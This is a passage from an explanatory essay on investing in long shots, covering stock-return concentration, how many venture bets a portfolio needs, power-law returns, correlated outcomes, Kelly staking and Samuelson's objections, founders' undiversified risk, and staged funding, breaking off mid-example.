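Hendrik Bessembinder has tracked all 29,754 common stocks listed in the United States between 1926 and 2025. His figures put the average annual return on American stocks at 10.1%. He measures the wealth each company created as what its shareholders gained beyond what they would have earned in one-month Treasury bills, as LeCompte explains on the research site CXO Advisory. The total came to about $91 trillion, and few companies account for it, according to the investment adviser IFA.

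| Share of the $91 trillion | Companies needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 25% | 8 |
| 50% | 46 |
| 75% | 208 |
| 100% | 1,082 |

The 1,082 companies are 3.72% of the 29,081 that issued the shares. The other 28,000 together did no better than Treasury bills.

Not all of the 96% were bad investments, since some of the 28,000 companies did very well and their gains offset the losses of the rest. The ranking is also in dollars, so a giant that grew moderately can rank above a small company that grew a hundredfold. Still, fewer than half of individual stocks made money over their time on the market, and 41% beat Treasury bills, according to Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* (2026). The median stock lost 6.9%, while the mean return was above 30,000%, because a few companies' returns compounded for decades.

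An investor who bought one stock at random and held it would therefore most likely have done worse than with Treasury bills. Buying every stock returned the 10.1% a year, because it included the 1,082 companies at the same prices everyone else paid, with very low costs.

A bettor who backs every horse in a race is certain to hold the winner but still loses money on average, because the track takes a cut of the pool and the race adds nothing to it. Buying every share has worked better because listed companies earn profits, and over the century investors bought those profits at prices low enough to leave a good return. Startups can also create wealth, but investors pay much higher costs to hold them than to hold listed shares.

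### When a long shot becomes popular

Popularity tends to raise a long shot's price and lower its return, and Harris and his co-authors tested a version of this for venture. They compared the money limited partners had committed to venture funds over two years, as a share of the stock market's total value, with the later results of funds started at that time. Funds started in years in the highest quarter for commitments had a PME 0.39 lower and an annual return 10 percentage points lower than funds started in years in the lowest quarter. For buyout funds, the PME was about 0.08 lower.

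The extra money may raise startups' valuations, or it may go to weaker companies that nobody would have backed before. Either would produce the pattern, so the test can't distinguish between them.

The test also uses little data. It covers funds started from 1993 to 2010, which gives 18 yearly results, and venture commitments peaked in 2000 and 2001, just before the worst returns. One boom and one bust could produce most of the relationship. An investor who bought when others were leaving would have done well in that period, but there has been only one such period to learn from.

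American venture investment reached a record in the first nine months of 2026, and AI companies received 82.7% of the money, according to PitchBook-NVCA. But the test measured limited partners' commitments, which have been weaker and have gone mainly to large, established firms. So the 1990s pattern isn't a direct forecast for funds starting now.

A high price can also be justified. Investors who bought into Anthropic in March 2025 paid far more than those who bought in 2023 and still made 15x at the listing. Their expected return was lower than the 2023 buyers' only if the company's chance of success hadn't risen as fast as its price, and nobody outside the company could have measured that chance at the time.

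## How many long shots does a portfolio need?

An investor can find long shots at good prices and still lose everything by buying too few of them. Suppose the investor splits the money equally among n independent bets, each with a 3% chance of returning 50x and a 97% chance of returning nothing. The chance that every bet fails is 0.97ⁿ, which is 74% for 10 bets, 40% for 30 and 5% for 100.

At a 3% hit rate, a portfolio needs 76 bets for a 90% chance of at least one 50x hit. When hit rates are low, the number needed is roughly 2.3 divided by the hit rate, so it is 22 at a 10% rate and 230 at 1%. If an investor expects a 3% rate but the true rate is 1%, 76 bets give only a 53% chance of a hit.

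One hit may also be too few. In a portfolio of 100 bets, a single 50x returns half the money, and it takes two to return all of it. The chance of exactly k hits is

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For 100 bets, this gives a 4.8% chance of no hits, a 14.7% chance of one and a 22.5% chance of two. The portfolio therefore has a 19% chance of losing money (zero or one hit), a 23% chance of breaking even (two hits) and a 58% chance of making a profit (three or more). The last column of the table shows the chance of beating 2.59x, which is what stocks return over ten years at 10% a year.

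| Bets | No hit | Loses money | Breaks even | Makes a profit | Beats 2.59x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 74% | 74% | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 23% |
| 100 | 5% | 19% | 23% | 58% | 8% |
| 300 | under 0.1% | 11% | 9% | 80% | 2% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 97% | under 0.1% |

A portfolio of 30 bets is slightly more likely to make a profit than one of 100, because the chance of a profit drops each time a portfolio grows large enough to need another hit. With 49 bets, one hit is enough, and the chance of a profit is 78%. With 51 bets, a profit takes two hits, and the chance drops to 45%. Real winners vary in size, so the chance doesn't drop as sharply in real portfolios.

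### The same average, a different typical result

Each bet receives an equal share of the money and returns 1.5 times that share on average, so the expected value is 1.5x in every row of the table. The number of bets changes how widely portfolio returns vary around that average. With 10 bets, 74% of portfolios return nothing and the other 26% return 5.7x on average, which works out to 1.5x overall. With 1,000 bets, most portfolios return close to 1.5x.

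The standard deviation, a measure of how far results spread around the average, is 8.5x for a single bet. It shrinks with the square root of the number of bets, to 0.85x for 100 and 0.27x for 1,000. Halving the spread therefore takes four times as many bets.

A larger portfolio is more likely to return close to the average, but an average of 1.5x over ten years is worse than stocks, so the last column of the table falls as the portfolio grows. An investor whose only aim was to beat stocks with these bets would do best with about 10 or 20 of them, but would usually lose everything.

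### When the winners have no fixed size

These results depend on every hit paying 50x. If returns follow a power law, a larger portfolio also has a better chance of containing a much bigger winner. Farina and colleagues give a rule in an appendix that the best return among n investments grows roughly as n^(1/(α − 1)), where α is the power law's exponent. At an exponent of 2.3, making ten times as many investments makes the best return about 5.9 times as large. Because each investment now gets a tenth of the money, the best one adds only 59% as much to the portfolio's multiple as before. At 2.05, it adds 90% as much. Below 2, the best return grows faster than the number of investments, so investing in more companies raises the portfolio's typical return.

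Reaction Wheel's *Power Laws in Venture Portfolio Construction* (2017), a post by the venture investor Jerry Neumann, assumes that a third of investments return nothing, a third return the stake, and the rest follow a power law with an exponent of 1.98. Under these assumptions, an investor needs at least 34 companies for a 90% chance of getting the money back, and 85 for an even chance of doubling it. The chance of doubling rises from 29% with 10 companies to 57% with 100 and 86% with 500, but the chance of making 10x on the whole portfolio only rises from 4% with 10 companies to 5% with 500.

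Neumann's portfolio of 34 companies is probably too small, because in his model two-thirds of investments at least return the money invested. In Correlation Ventures' records, only 35% did.

He also objected to simulations that draw portfolios from a list of past deals, because the list may not include the largest winners. A widely used set of 1,137 angel investments returned 2.43x on average. When he added estimated returns for the first investments in Google, Uber and WhatsApp, which he admitted was cherry-picking, the average rose more than sevenfold, to above 18x.

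### AngelList's simulation

Othman tested portfolios of 10 companies, drawn repeatedly at random from the 1,808 AngelList deals he had used to estimate the exponent. Investing equally in all 1,808 beat 66% of these portfolios before fees. The most common result for a portfolio of 10 was a small gain, well below the return on the whole list, though the best of 50,000 draws typically made about 19x.

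Before fees, random portfolios of 10 have the same average return as the whole list. Most of them return less than the list because they miss the biggest winners, and the few that include one return far more.

After fees, buying everything beat 74% of the portfolios. Othman assumed that fund managers take 10% of the money in management fees over the fund's life, plus 20% of the portfolio's profit. He charged the investor who buys everything no management fee, but took 20% of the profit on each winning deal without subtracting losses on the others. Results were similar for other portfolios of fewer than 100 companies. With 100 or more, the managers' returns were consistently below the return on the whole list, because a portfolio that large earns roughly the average before fees and less than the average after the management fee.

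To allow for winners missing from the data, he repeated the test on five artificial sets of 1,808 deals, drawing the winners' returns from his power law. Buying every deal did slightly better, beating a median of 73% of portfolios before fees and 78% after. AngelList has a financial interest in this conclusion, since it earns money when people invest through its platform and has sold funds that spread investors' money across many startups.

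### Moonfire's simulation

Farina and colleagues simulated a pool of 60,000 startup investments, about three years' worth, and drew funds of between 1 and 300 investments from it, 100,000 of each size. They repeated this with 20 different pools. With their usual exponent of 2.05, larger funds were safer. The chance of losing money was close to zero above 200 companies, and no fund of 100 returned less than 0.55x. The chance of doubling the money rose steeply with fund size, while the chance of making 5x or 10x barely changed.

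A larger portfolio helps less if returns are capped. If no investment can return more than 50x, the chance of doubling the money rises until the portfolio has 40 companies, then falls. With a cap of 100x, it rises until 100 companies, then stays level. This is because a fund's result settles near the average return as the fund adds companies. Under the formula, that average is below 2x with either cap, at about 1.7x with the lower and 1.9x with the higher.

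Poor deals have a similar effect. Farina and colleagues modeled a weak picker with an exponent of 2.5, for whom the formula gives an average return of about 0.85x. This investor does slightly better with as few companies as possible, because each extra one makes a loss more likely. The researchers also found that larger portfolios are more likely to lose money when the exponent is 2.3 for everyone. That is harder to accept, because the average return is then still about 1.3x, so a large enough portfolio should make money.

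Moonfire invests at the pre-seed and seed stages, so it benefits if limited partners believe that large portfolios of very young companies are safe. Its results with capped returns are more credible because they weaken that case.

An exponent of 2.3 can describe a good market in Othman's simulation and a bad one in Farina and colleagues' because it covers different deals in each. Othman fitted his exponent to profitable deals only and took the share of losing deals separately from AngelList's data. Farina and colleagues use one curve for every deal, so raising the exponent from 2.05 to 2.3 makes the wins smaller and also cuts the share of profitable deals from 33% to 26%. At 2.3, profitable deals have the same distribution in both models, with about 5% reaching 10x and an average of 4.3x. Those deals alone would return 2.2x on the whole portfolio if half of all deals were profitable, but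 they return 1.1x if 26% are.

### What happened to actual investors

Simulated investors pick at random, but *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns* (Koh and Othman, 2020) covers 10,665 real AngelList investors. The median return was 0% a year among the 61% who held five or fewer investments, compared with 9.1% among those who held more. Almost 90% of investors with 90 or more investments had positive returns, compared with fewer than half of those with three or fewer. Many of these gains were still unrealized.

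Any skewed bet would produce this rise in the median. Koh and Othman also found that the average annual return rose with portfolio size, by about 0.07 percentage points per company, and took this as evidence for an exponent below 2. But average annual returns rise with size even for the 3% bet, which has the same expected value at every portfolio size. Over ten years, a single bet returns 48% a year if it hits and −100% if it fails, which averages to about −96%. Portfolios of 100 such bets average about −2% a year. The average multiple is 1.5x in both cases, but a total loss lowers an average of annual rates far more than a 50x win raises it.

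Koh and Othman themselves offered another explanation, that better investors may also make more investments. Their paper also promotes AngelList's Access Fund, a broad fund with a typical minimum of $125,000.

### Seven companies or all of them

Peter Thiel, whom Othman quotes, advises investors to hold only seven or eight companies, each of which they believe could return 10x. Part of the reasoning is that one 8x winner returns the whole fund when it holds eight equal stakes, while a fund with 100 stakes needs a 100x winner. But to have a 90% chance of at least one 10x among eight companies, an investor needs a hit rate of 25%, and only about 4% of financings in Correlation's records reached 10x. At that rate, eight companies have a 28% chance of including one. Thiel's advice therefore suits only investors who can pick several times better than average.

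Othman (2019), in *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, argued that seed investors should put money into every credible deal. In his simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors beat an index of all the deals, even when they had some skill. He also argued that missing the best seed deal could cause "a theoretically infinite amount of regret", but the regret is infinite only if the power-law exponent of returns is below 2. The next year, he fit AngelList's winners and got an exponent of 2.3, though that data also covered somewhat later rounds.

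Nine years earlier, Fred Wilson had rejected the idea of doing every deal. He pointed out in *For startups, there’s more than just hits and misses* (2010) that hardly anyone can get into every deal, and that the one an investor can't get into may well be the big winner.

His objection matters only if the missing deals are better than the rest. An investor who misses a third of all deals at random keeps the 3% hit rate and the 1.5x return. But if the investor misses only one deal in a hundred, and it is one of the three 50x winners, the return drops to about 1.01x.

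AngelList's own data partly support Wilson. Othman (2025), in *The Truth About Check Sizing*, analyzed more than 15,000 seed deals and found that investors' smaller-than-usual checks did better than their usual ones. He presumes that investors wrote small checks when a round was too popular for them to invest more. If so, even someone who gets into every deal will hold too little of the best ones. Othman published *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed* in September 2026.

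Wilson's alternative is to choose carefully, keep total losses below a third of the deals, and make money on the companies in the middle. He says he built his record this way from 1990 to 2005 with only one 100x return, and that the method can earn around 50% a year before fees. This is one successful investor's account, and the period included the internet boom. In the mix of results Levine took from Correlation, investments that returned less than 10x averaged about 1.1x, so the average investor would earn little from the middle.

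Nada (2026) argues in *The Myth of the VC Power Law* that a fund needs enough winners that are large relative to its own size, but doesn't need one of the ten largest exits in history. A 10% stake in a $1B exit returns all of a $100M fund but only a tenth of a $1B fund. Nada writes for the venture firm ACME, and he, Thiel and Wilson all have reason to defend selection, because a manager who can't choose well can't justify high fees.

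Whether an investor should concentrate on fewer deals depends on how quickly the quality of their picks declines. Suppose their best 20 deals each have a 6% chance of returning 50x, and the next 80 each have a 3% chance.

| | Best 20 only | All 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.0x | 1.8x |
| Chance of losing money | 29% | 12% |
| Chance of a profit | 71% | 70% |
| Chance of beating 2.59x | 34% | 15% |

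An investor who can identify the best 20 of the 100 startups should probably back only those. If the investor is wrong and all 100 have a 3% chance, the 20 picks have the same 1.5x average return as the rest and a 54% chance of returning nothing. In AngelList's *Are Consensus Seed Rounds Better?*, Othman argues that founders of promising-looking startups capture most of the extra value by charging investors a higher price, which would leave investors little to gain from spotting them.

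### Bets that fail together

The calculations so far treat the bets as independent, but startups depend on the same investors, customers and stock market. Suppose there is an even chance of a boom, in which 5% of bets return 50x, or a bust, in which 1% do. The overall hit rate is still 3% and the expected value still 1.5x. But an investor who makes 100 bets in the same period has a 19% chance of no hit, compared with 5% if the bets were independent, and a 39% chance of losing money, compared with 19%.

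Adding more bets in that period makes a loss more likely. A thousand bets return about 0.5x in a bust and about 2.5x in a boom, so the chance of losing money is almost exactly 50%. If the bets were independent, it would be 2%. Ten thousand bets would be no safer, because they would all face the same boom or bust.

Spreading the bets over time helps. If the investor makes 10 bets in each of ten periods, and each period has its own even chance of a boom or a bust, the chance of losing money falls from 39% to 21%, almost as low as for independent bets.

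Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, applied a method banks use to model loans that default together. They gave each company a hidden score that combines its own luck with shocks it shares with companies with the same industry, region or type of founder. A company becomes a unicorn if its score is high enough. In a portfolio of 40 companies, each with a 4% chance of becoming a unicorn, the expected number of unicorns is 1.6, however closely the companies' fortunes are linked. But the chance of having none rises from 19.6% if the companies are independent to 32.4% if all are in one industry.

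Spreading the 40 companies across five industries lowered the chance of having no unicorns only to 29.2%, and it rose back to 32.5% once the model included shared regions and founder types. Doubling each company's chance of becoming a unicorn from 4% to 8% reduced that risk proportionally less when outcomes were linked (from 33.4% to 14.0%) than when they were independent (from 19.6% to 3.7%). As the portfolio grew from 5 to 40 companies, the expected number of unicorns rose in proportion, but each extra company reduced the risk of having none by less than the one before.

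The sizes of these effects are uncertain. Sakamoto and colleagues took the average correlation, 0.12, from research on bank loans and estimated the links between groups from the prices of listed shares. They also counted unicorns without considering what investors had paid, so a unicorn could return 5 times the investment or 100 times. Two of the four researchers work for Vela Research, which is tied to a venture firm, and one works for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, so they may gain from interest in this kind of modeling.

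Othman (2026), in *Is Venture Capital Intrinsically Cyclical?*, found signs that actual valuations rise and fall together. He followed a portfolio with $1 in each of almost 1,500 seed deals from 2015 to 2017. Its value rose sharply in the 2021–2022 boom, then mostly leveled off at around five times its level at the start of 2018. Each month's change largely continued those of the previous two months, and only about 23% of it was new.

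The portfolio looked safe because its value changed smoothly, with a volatility of 9.3% a year. When Othman removed the month-to-month persistence in those changes, the volatility rose to 30.7%. He concluded that spreading money across years may matter as much as spreading it across companies. He works for AngelList Asset Management, which sells venture funds, but this advice would apply to any manager's funds.

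A single venture fund can't spread its investments very widely over time, because it makes most of them within three to five years. Limited partners can, by committing money to new funds every year, including the years after a crash when few others want to. This also lets them invest in many companies without any one manager holding 100, since ten funds with 20 different companies each hold 200 in total.

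## How much should be staked on each long shot, and who can bear the risk?

Spreading money over many bets only works for someone who still has money for the next one. Suppose a person with $100,000 stakes all of it on a bet with a 3% chance of returning 50x. The expected value is $150,000, but 97 times in 100 they end up with nothing. If they stake everything again after each win, the expected value after three bets is $337,500, but they have only a 1-in-37,000 chance of ending up with $12.5 billion and will otherwise have nothing.

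Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, describes a gambler who bets at even money and wins more often than he loses. Staking all his capital every time gives him the highest expected value, but if he keeps doing it indefinitely, he is certain to go broke. Expected value counts every dollar equally, however much the bettor owns, so it can't determine how much to stake.

### What a gamble is worth to one person

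An extra $10,000 matters a great deal to someone with $10,000 in the bank and very little to someone with $10M. Utility is a number for how much a given level of wealth is worth to a person, and each extra dollar adds less of it. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Someone who maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total.

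In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed measuring utility by the logarithm of wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same utility. He wanted to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play a certain coin game. The game pays $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 if it comes on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the average payoff, so the average is infinite. Under Bernoulli's measure, the game is worth $2 to someone with no other money.

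That $2 is a certainty equivalent, the sure sum worth as much to a person as the gamble. To work one out for the 3% bet, suppose someone with $100,000 stakes $10,000. They end up with $90,000 if the bet fails and $590,000 if it succeeds, which averages $105,000. With logarithmic utility, the expected utility is

0.97 × ln(90,000) + 0.03 × ln(590,000) = 11.464

which is the logarithm of about $95,200. The bet gains $5,000 on average, but taking it is as bad for this person as losing $4,800 for certain.

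The same $10,000 bet is worth more to richer people. The table also shows a more cautious person, with a relative risk aversion of two. Relative risk aversion measures how fast the value of extra money declines as wealth grows, and it is one for logarithmic utility. At two, a person would refuse a bet with an even chance of losing half their wealth, however large the prize for winning.

| Wealth | Average gain from the bet | Worth with logarithmic utility | Worth with risk aversion of two |
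|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | −$4,800 | −$7,700 |
| $1M | $5,000 | +$2,200 | +$70 |
| $10M | $5,000 | +$4,600 | +$4,300 |

Someone with logarithmic utility should turn the bet down if they have less than about $430,000. If they have $10M, the bet is worth almost its average gain to them.

### The stake that makes wealth grow fastest

John Kelly, who worked on communication theory at Bell Labs, asked what share of their money a gambler should stake if they can bet again and again. For the 3% bet, suppose the gambler always stakes a fraction f of current wealth. A hit multiplies wealth by 1 + 49f, and a miss multiplies it by 1 − f. If W of the first n bets are hits, the starting wealth V₀ has become

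V = V₀ × (1 + 49f)ᵂ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵂ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over a long run, W/n settles at 3%, so the average logarithmic growth per bet is

g(f) = 0.03 × ln(1 + 49f) + 0.97 × ln(1 − f)

This is also the expected logarithm of wealth after one bet, which means that the fastest growth and the highest expected logarithmic utility come from the same stake. Setting the derivative to zero gives

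1.47 / (1 + 49f) = 0.97 / (1 − f)

and f = 0.50/49, or 1.02%. For any hit rate p and multiple M, when misses return nothing, the Kelly stake is

f = (pM − 1) / (M − 1)

or the average gain per dollar divided by the profit per dollar on a hit.

The next table shows how $100 changes over 100 bets in a row. Three hits is the median result, and the last column averages over every possible number of hits.

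| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet | $100 after 100 bets with three hits | Average over all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.17% | $119 | $128 |
| 1% | +0.22% | $125 | $165 |
| 2% | +0.09% | $109 | $270 |
| 5% | −1.3% | $28 | $1,181 |
| 10% | −4.8% | 75 cents | $13,150 |

Growth turns negative at a stake of roughly 2.3%. At 5%, wealth shrinks by about 1.3% per bet, even though every bet returns an average of $1.50 per dollar. About 32 misses come with each hit, and 32 losses of 5% leave 19% of the money. A hit then multiplies that by 3.45, which restores only about 66% of the starting amount. The average in the last column keeps rising because of a few runs with many hits.

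Long shots call for small stakes even when they are very good bets. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, gives the example of an investment that is equally likely to halve or quadruple. Its average return is 2.25x, and an investor who wants to maximize long-run growth puts five-sixths of their money into it. A bet with a 3% chance of returning 75x and a 97% chance of returning nothing has the same average return, but its growth-maximizing stake, known as the Kelly stake, is 1.7% of the investor's money.

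### Where the formula stops fitting

Kelly wrote that his result requires a gambler who can reinvest profits and control the size of each bet. He imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That man should ignore growth and put the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest expected value. Someone who invests a small, fixed part of their salary each year is in a similar position.

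A winning venture investment takes about ten years to pay out, so investors can't easily reinvest the proceeds and have to make many bets at once. With 100 such bets, each independent and with a 3% chance of returning 50x, an investor's wealth grows fastest with about 0.76% of it in each bet, or 76% in total. The rest is held back for the 5% chance that every bet fails.

Those stakes are calculated as if money held back earns nothing. If it could grow 2.59 times in stocks over the ten years, the best stake on the 3% bet would be zero, because the bet returns only 1.5x on average. If winners returned 100x, the best stake would be about 0.4%. These figures treat the return on stocks as certain, which it isn't, but the stake clearly depends on what the money could earn elsewhere.

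The stake also depends heavily on the hit rate. With 50x winners, it is 2.0% of wealth at a 4% hit rate, 1.0% at 3%, and zero at 2%. An investor who stakes 1% believing the hit rate is 3% loses 0.19% per bet if the rate is actually 2%.

Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025) note in *Optimal Betting* that staking too little only slows growth, while staking too much can lead to ruin. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake a set fraction of the full Kelly amount, a practice called fractional Kelly. Half the Kelly stake on the 3% bet still gives 78% of the maximum growth. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite work by Rising and Wyner showing that an investor who lowers an uncertain estimate of returns towards the safe rate ends up, in effect, using fractional Kelly.

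Even someone who knows the odds exactly can have a terrible run. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports a simulation that he and Donald Hausch published in 1986. Each simulated gambler started with $1,000 and made 700 bets that returned $1.14 per dollar on average, with chances of winning between 19% and 57%.

| Out of 1,000 runs | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
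|---|---|---|
| Ended with more than $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Ended with more than $100,000 | 166 | 1 |
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Worst final wealth | $18 | $145 |

Someone who stakes 1% of their remaining wealth on each of 100 bets with a 3% chance of success has about a 5% chance of losing every one, which would cost them 63% of their money. *A Rational Risk Policy*, a paper on losing streaks in favorable bets, argues that people who expect such streaks are more likely to stick to their plan during one.

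### Is growth what everyone should want?

Kelly denied that his rule had anything to do with how much the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because the logarithms of successive results add up, so the law of large numbers applies to them. In a game that never ends, a gambler who uses the Kelly stake is certain to eventually get ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction, and to stay ahead.

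The economist Paul Samuelson objected for decades to treating Kelly's betting rule as right for everybody. He accepted Kelly's mathematics, as *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) explains, but argued that no single strategy can maximize every utility function. He argued this in words of one syllable in a 1979 paper, reprinted as *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011). He granted that someone who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", where N is the number of bets, but Samuelson would still be acting on his own taste for risk.

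Someone with a risk aversion of two does best by staking 0.46% of their wealth on each bet with a 3% chance of success, whether they have ten bets ahead or ten thousand. Over a long enough run they will almost certainly end up poorer than a Kelly bettor. They accept this because they would have more left after a bad run, when money matters most to them. Someone who cares only about average wealth would stake everything and almost certainly go broke.

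In his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson had already attacked the rule of choosing whichever option will probably leave you richer. Someone who follows it would take a 51% chance of winning $1M against a 49% chance of losing $1M. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose option X offers a 51% chance of a small gain and a 49% chance of a large loss, option Y changes nothing, and option Z offers a 51% chance of a small loss and a 49% chance of a large gain. Someone following the rule would choose X over Y and Y over Z. But if X and Z are independent, they would also choose Z over X, because Z does worse only when X brings its small gain and Z its small loss, which happens about 26% of the time.

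Ziemba, who has used Kelly methods for decades, concedes nearly all of this. He says Kelly's supporters never claimed to maximize other people's utility, and he recommends smaller stakes for anyone who wants more safety. He also quotes Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory, who thought it fair to say that the Kelly investor "does better" in the long run, but added that this doesn't settle what someone with a finite life and bills to pay should do.

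Another reply is that the logarithm measures growth rather than taste. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* argues that when gains and losses multiply wealth, the logarithm measures how fast one person's wealth grows over time, and that Bernoulli found the right formula for the wrong reason. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* offers some experimental evidence that people behave this way. Participants' choices roughly fitted logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and linear utility when gambles added to it. But this shows how people choose, and Samuelson's question was whether they must choose that way.

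He was right about the logic, and Kelly had said much the same in 1956. If the game stops after a fixed number of bets, Kelly wrote, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune. The Kelly stake is still a useful upper limit for anyone at least as cautious as logarithmic utility implies. For the 3% bet, that limit is 1.0% of their wealth, and many sensible people would stake less.

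### Adding bets and splitting them

Samuelson's 1963 paper is known for a bet he offered some colleagues over lunch. They would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One refused, saying he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but offered to take 100 such bets because he thought the law of averages would make him almost sure to come out ahead.

He was right about the odds, since he needed only 34 correct calls out of 100 to make a profit, and the chance of getting at least that many is above 99%. But he could also lose as much as $10,000. Samuelson called the reasoning a fallacy of large numbers and proved that someone who would refuse a bet at every level of wealth they might reach along the way should also refuse any sequence of such bets. Whatever happened in the earlier bets, they would refuse the last one if they could. The second-to-last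 bet then becomes the last, so they would refuse that too, and so on back to the first.

Samuelson warned against applying the theorem when its condition about wealth doesn't hold. Someone who refuses one bet today but would accept it after a few wins may reasonably accept a long sequence. This probably describes most people. With logarithmic utility, only someone with less than $200 in total wealth would refuse the coin toss, so the colleague's refusal suggests loss aversion rather than ordinary caution about his total wealth.

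Samuelson thought that his colleague should have asked for 100 bets that each risked $1 to win $2. Adding more bets of the same size increases the total risk, but splitting a fixed sum among many bets reduces it. For a bet with a 3% chance of a 50x return, the difference looks like this.

| | Total staked | Average gain | Standard deviation | Chance of losing everything staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
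| One bet of $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 | 97% |
| 100 bets of $10,000 | $1M | $500,000 | $853,000 | 5% |
| 100 bets of $100 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $8,500 | 5% |

The second investor is very likely to win something but could lose $1M. The third has the same average gain as the first, with a tenth of the spread. For a person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility, staking $10,000 on a single bet is as bad as a certain loss of $4,800, but splitting it across 100 independent bets is as good as a certain gain of about $4,700.

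A venture fund splits a fixed pool of money among its companies. A pension fund with $10B that commits $50M to a fund of 100 companies has $500,000 in each one, or 0.005% of its wealth. Samuelson pointed out that an insurer that covers twice as many ships doubles its largest possible loss, and that its owners are safer only if twice as many of them share it. Similarly, a limited partner that doubles its commitment because the fund now holds twice as many companies is adding bets instead of splitting its stake, and takes on more total risk.

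Samuelson argued that anyone who follows expected utility should accept a favorable bet if the stake is small enough, because utility is almost a straight line over a small range of wealth. Most individuals can't make bets that small on startups, because few companies will sell anyone $100 of shares. They need a fund to split their money among many startups, and founders can't split their bet at all.

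### The founder's side of the same bet

A founder puts years of work, and often most of their wealth, into one company. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied what founders of venture-backed companies received over about 20 years. Founders get a below-market salary and a share of the company's value when it goes public or is sold. That share averaged $5.8M per founder, but almost three-quarters received nothing at exit, and a few received more than $1B.

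The average is, if anything, slightly low. Reducing Suffering's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup* points out that one of the paper's tables gives $5.8M as the advantage over a salaried job for a founder who doesn't mind risk.

For a founder with a risk aversion of two, Hall and Woodward found that the whole gamble was worth only slightly more than zero. A simplified version shows how $5.8M can shrink so far. Suppose a founder has $200,000 in savings, a 75% chance of receiving nothing and a 25% chance of receiving $23.2M. With a risk aversion of two, utility is −1/wealth, and the certainty equivalent is

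1 / (0.75/200,000 + 0.25/23,400,000) = $265,900

The gamble is therefore worth about $66,000 to this founder, before subtracting any salary they give up. Raising the prize to $23B for each winner would add less than $1,000 to that value, because no prize can make up for a 75% chance of being left with $200,000. For a founder with $5M in savings, the original gamble would be worth about $1.3M.

The founder would gain by trading some of the upside for a payment if the company fails, and a diversified investor would buy that upside at a reasonable price. Hall and Woodward explain that venture capitalists refuse to make this trade because they want founders to work hard for the exit. The trade would also appeal most to founders who privately doubt their company.

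Ewens, Nanda and Stanton argue in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Non-Diversifiable Risk* (2019) that this picture is too bleak. Hall and Woodward assumed that founders earn $150,000 a year for as long as the company stays private. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton instead used 2015 and 2017 pay surveys of venture-backed technology companies, in which founder-CEOs averaged less than $115,000 in cash before their company had revenue, nearly $250,000 once it had up to $10M in revenue, and more than $300,000 between $10M and $25M.

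The low-paid stage is also short. Within three years of founding, 80% of these chief executives had either left or reached the milestones that bring higher pay. When Ewens and his co-authors added the rising salaries to Hall and Woodward's model, founding such a company was worth the risk for nearly everyone with ordinary risk aversion. They estimated that fewer than 1% of people would be better off not founding one, mostly people who earned more than $350,000 and had not yet saved much.

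These results weaken Hall and Woodward's claim that founding barely pays, but the gamble is still worth less to a founder than the $5.8M average, possibly far less. The surveys also cover founders who run the company, and other co-founders may not get the same raises. A later version, *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020), concluded that the appeal for high earners depends mainly on how long the first product takes to develop. A founder who expects to spend eight years on a new drug faces a much worse gamble than one who can sell software within a year.

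Investors in the same kind of company did better. Hall and Woodward, in *The Incentives to Start New Companies*, followed most American venture-backed companies from 1987 to 2005 and found that outside investors earned substantially more than they would have from listed shares. Most of the extra return was a reward for market risk, and the rest may have been luck. But the investors could spread the risk of one company failing across many companies, which the founders couldn't do.

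This difference can make founders and investors disagree about whether to sell. Suppose a founder and a fund each own 20% of a company, and a buyer offers $50M for it, which would give each of them $10M. If they refuse, the company has a 10% chance of selling for $1B, which would give each of them $200M, and a 90% chance of becoming worthless. Refusing is worth $20M to each on average, so a fund with 100 such stakes should turn the offer down. For a founder with $200,000 in savings and logarithmic utility, refusing is worth about as much as a guaranteed $200,000, so the founder should take the $10M.

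## Can investors improve the odds by choosing, pricing and staging their bets?

Investors can put money into a company gradually and stop after bad news, whereas a founder commits years of work to one company before knowing whether it will succeed. Being able to stop early can make an investment worthwhile even if funding it all at once would lose money on average. Investors can also try to choose better companies or pay less for them, though both are hard.

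### Paying for a test first

Kerr and colleagues describe a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Its average gain is

0.01 × 10,000 − 110 = −$10

so nobody should fund it. Now suppose a test can separate promising projects from hopeless ones. One project in ten passes, and those that pass have a 10% chance of success. The overall chance is still 1%, but a project that has passed is worth

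0.10 × 10,000 − 110 = $890

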